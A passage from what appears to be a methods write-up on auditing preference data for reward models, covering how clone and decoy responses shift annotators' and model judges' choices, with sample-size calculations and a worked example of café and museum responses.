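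The policy matters because a modest change in scores can change it a lot. Suppose the audit started with an even mix of café, history and museum responses in the pool, then added museum clones until they made up 60%. The score gap between cafés and history would move by only 0.28. If the base model writes café and history responses equally often, an ideal policy with $\beta$ at 10 would go from choosing cafés over history 66% of the time to doing so 11% of the time.

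Ahmmed and Tuhin ran a comparable test on models that pick from a list, adding as many as five paraphrases of a wrong option. With five, one model's accuracy fell from 88% to 56%, and 40% of its decisions changed. That model reads all the options together, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict the effect on rewards fitted to pairs. It is still worth testing those rewards with different numbers of paraphrases, because a reward might be unaffected by one but not by five.

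### A decoy audit

For decoys, the developer has to experiment on the annotators themselves.

1. Choose pairs of responses that people pick about equally often, such as the full museum response and the café response, for many different prompts.
2. Write an inferior version of one of them, for instance by removing facts from the museum response. Check in separate pairs that nearly everyone prefers the full version to the thin one, and that opinion is divided between the thin one and the café response.
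3. For each prompt, assign annotators at random to see either the two originals alone or the two originals with the decoy. Shuffle the positions.
4. Among annotators who chose one of the originals, compare the museum response's share in the two groups.

Two more groups make the result easier to interpret. One sees a decoy of the café response, which should move the shares in the opposite direction. The other sees an unrelated third response, which separates the effect of a decoy from that of having more to read.

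If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the museum response's shares in the two groups, the number of usable labels that each group needs is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level. A shift from 50% to 55% needs about 1,560 labels per group, and a shift to 60% needs about 385. To detect a shift to 52%, the developer would need about 9,800. A label is usable only if the annotator chose an original, so if one in ten annotators picks the decoy, the group that sees it must be correspondingly larger. Several labels from one person also count for less than the same number from different people. Even so, two groups of 1,560 come to little more than 1% of the number of choices in Community Alignment.

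The comparison leaves out choices of the decoy because a fitted reward depends on how the two originals fare against each other. The raw shares are needed as well, as two possible results from 100 annotators show:

| | Full museum response | Café response | Thin museum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 50 | 50 | – |
| With decoy, result A | 48 | 42 | 10 |
| With decoy, result B | 40 | 50 | 10 |

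In result A, the full museum response loses two choices, so judging by its raw share, the decoy doesn't seem to have helped it. But its share of the choices between the originals rises to 53%, and a softmax reward would score it above the café response. In result B, its share of those choices drops to 44%, but the thin response may not have changed anyone's mind about museums and cafés. The raw shares show that the café response kept all 50 of its choices, so perhaps ten people who wanted a museum response took the thin one instead of the full one.

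A full ranking would settle the question because it would show which original each annotator preferred, including those who put the thin response first. If the dataset normally records only a winner, annotators should choose the winner first and then rank the rest, so that the audit still tests the usual task.

The developer should also report results separately for each type of decoy. A decoy with missing facts might help the target while a padded one hurts it, and an overall average could hide both effects. To test for carry-over in data collected as pairs, the developer can have one group start by comparing the full and thin museum responses while another group starts with an unrelated pair. Both groups then compare the full museum response with the café response.

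The same design works for model judges and costs much less. Having a judge assess one slate a thousand times shows only how it behaves on that prompt, so the developer should spend the budget on more prompts rather than more repeats.
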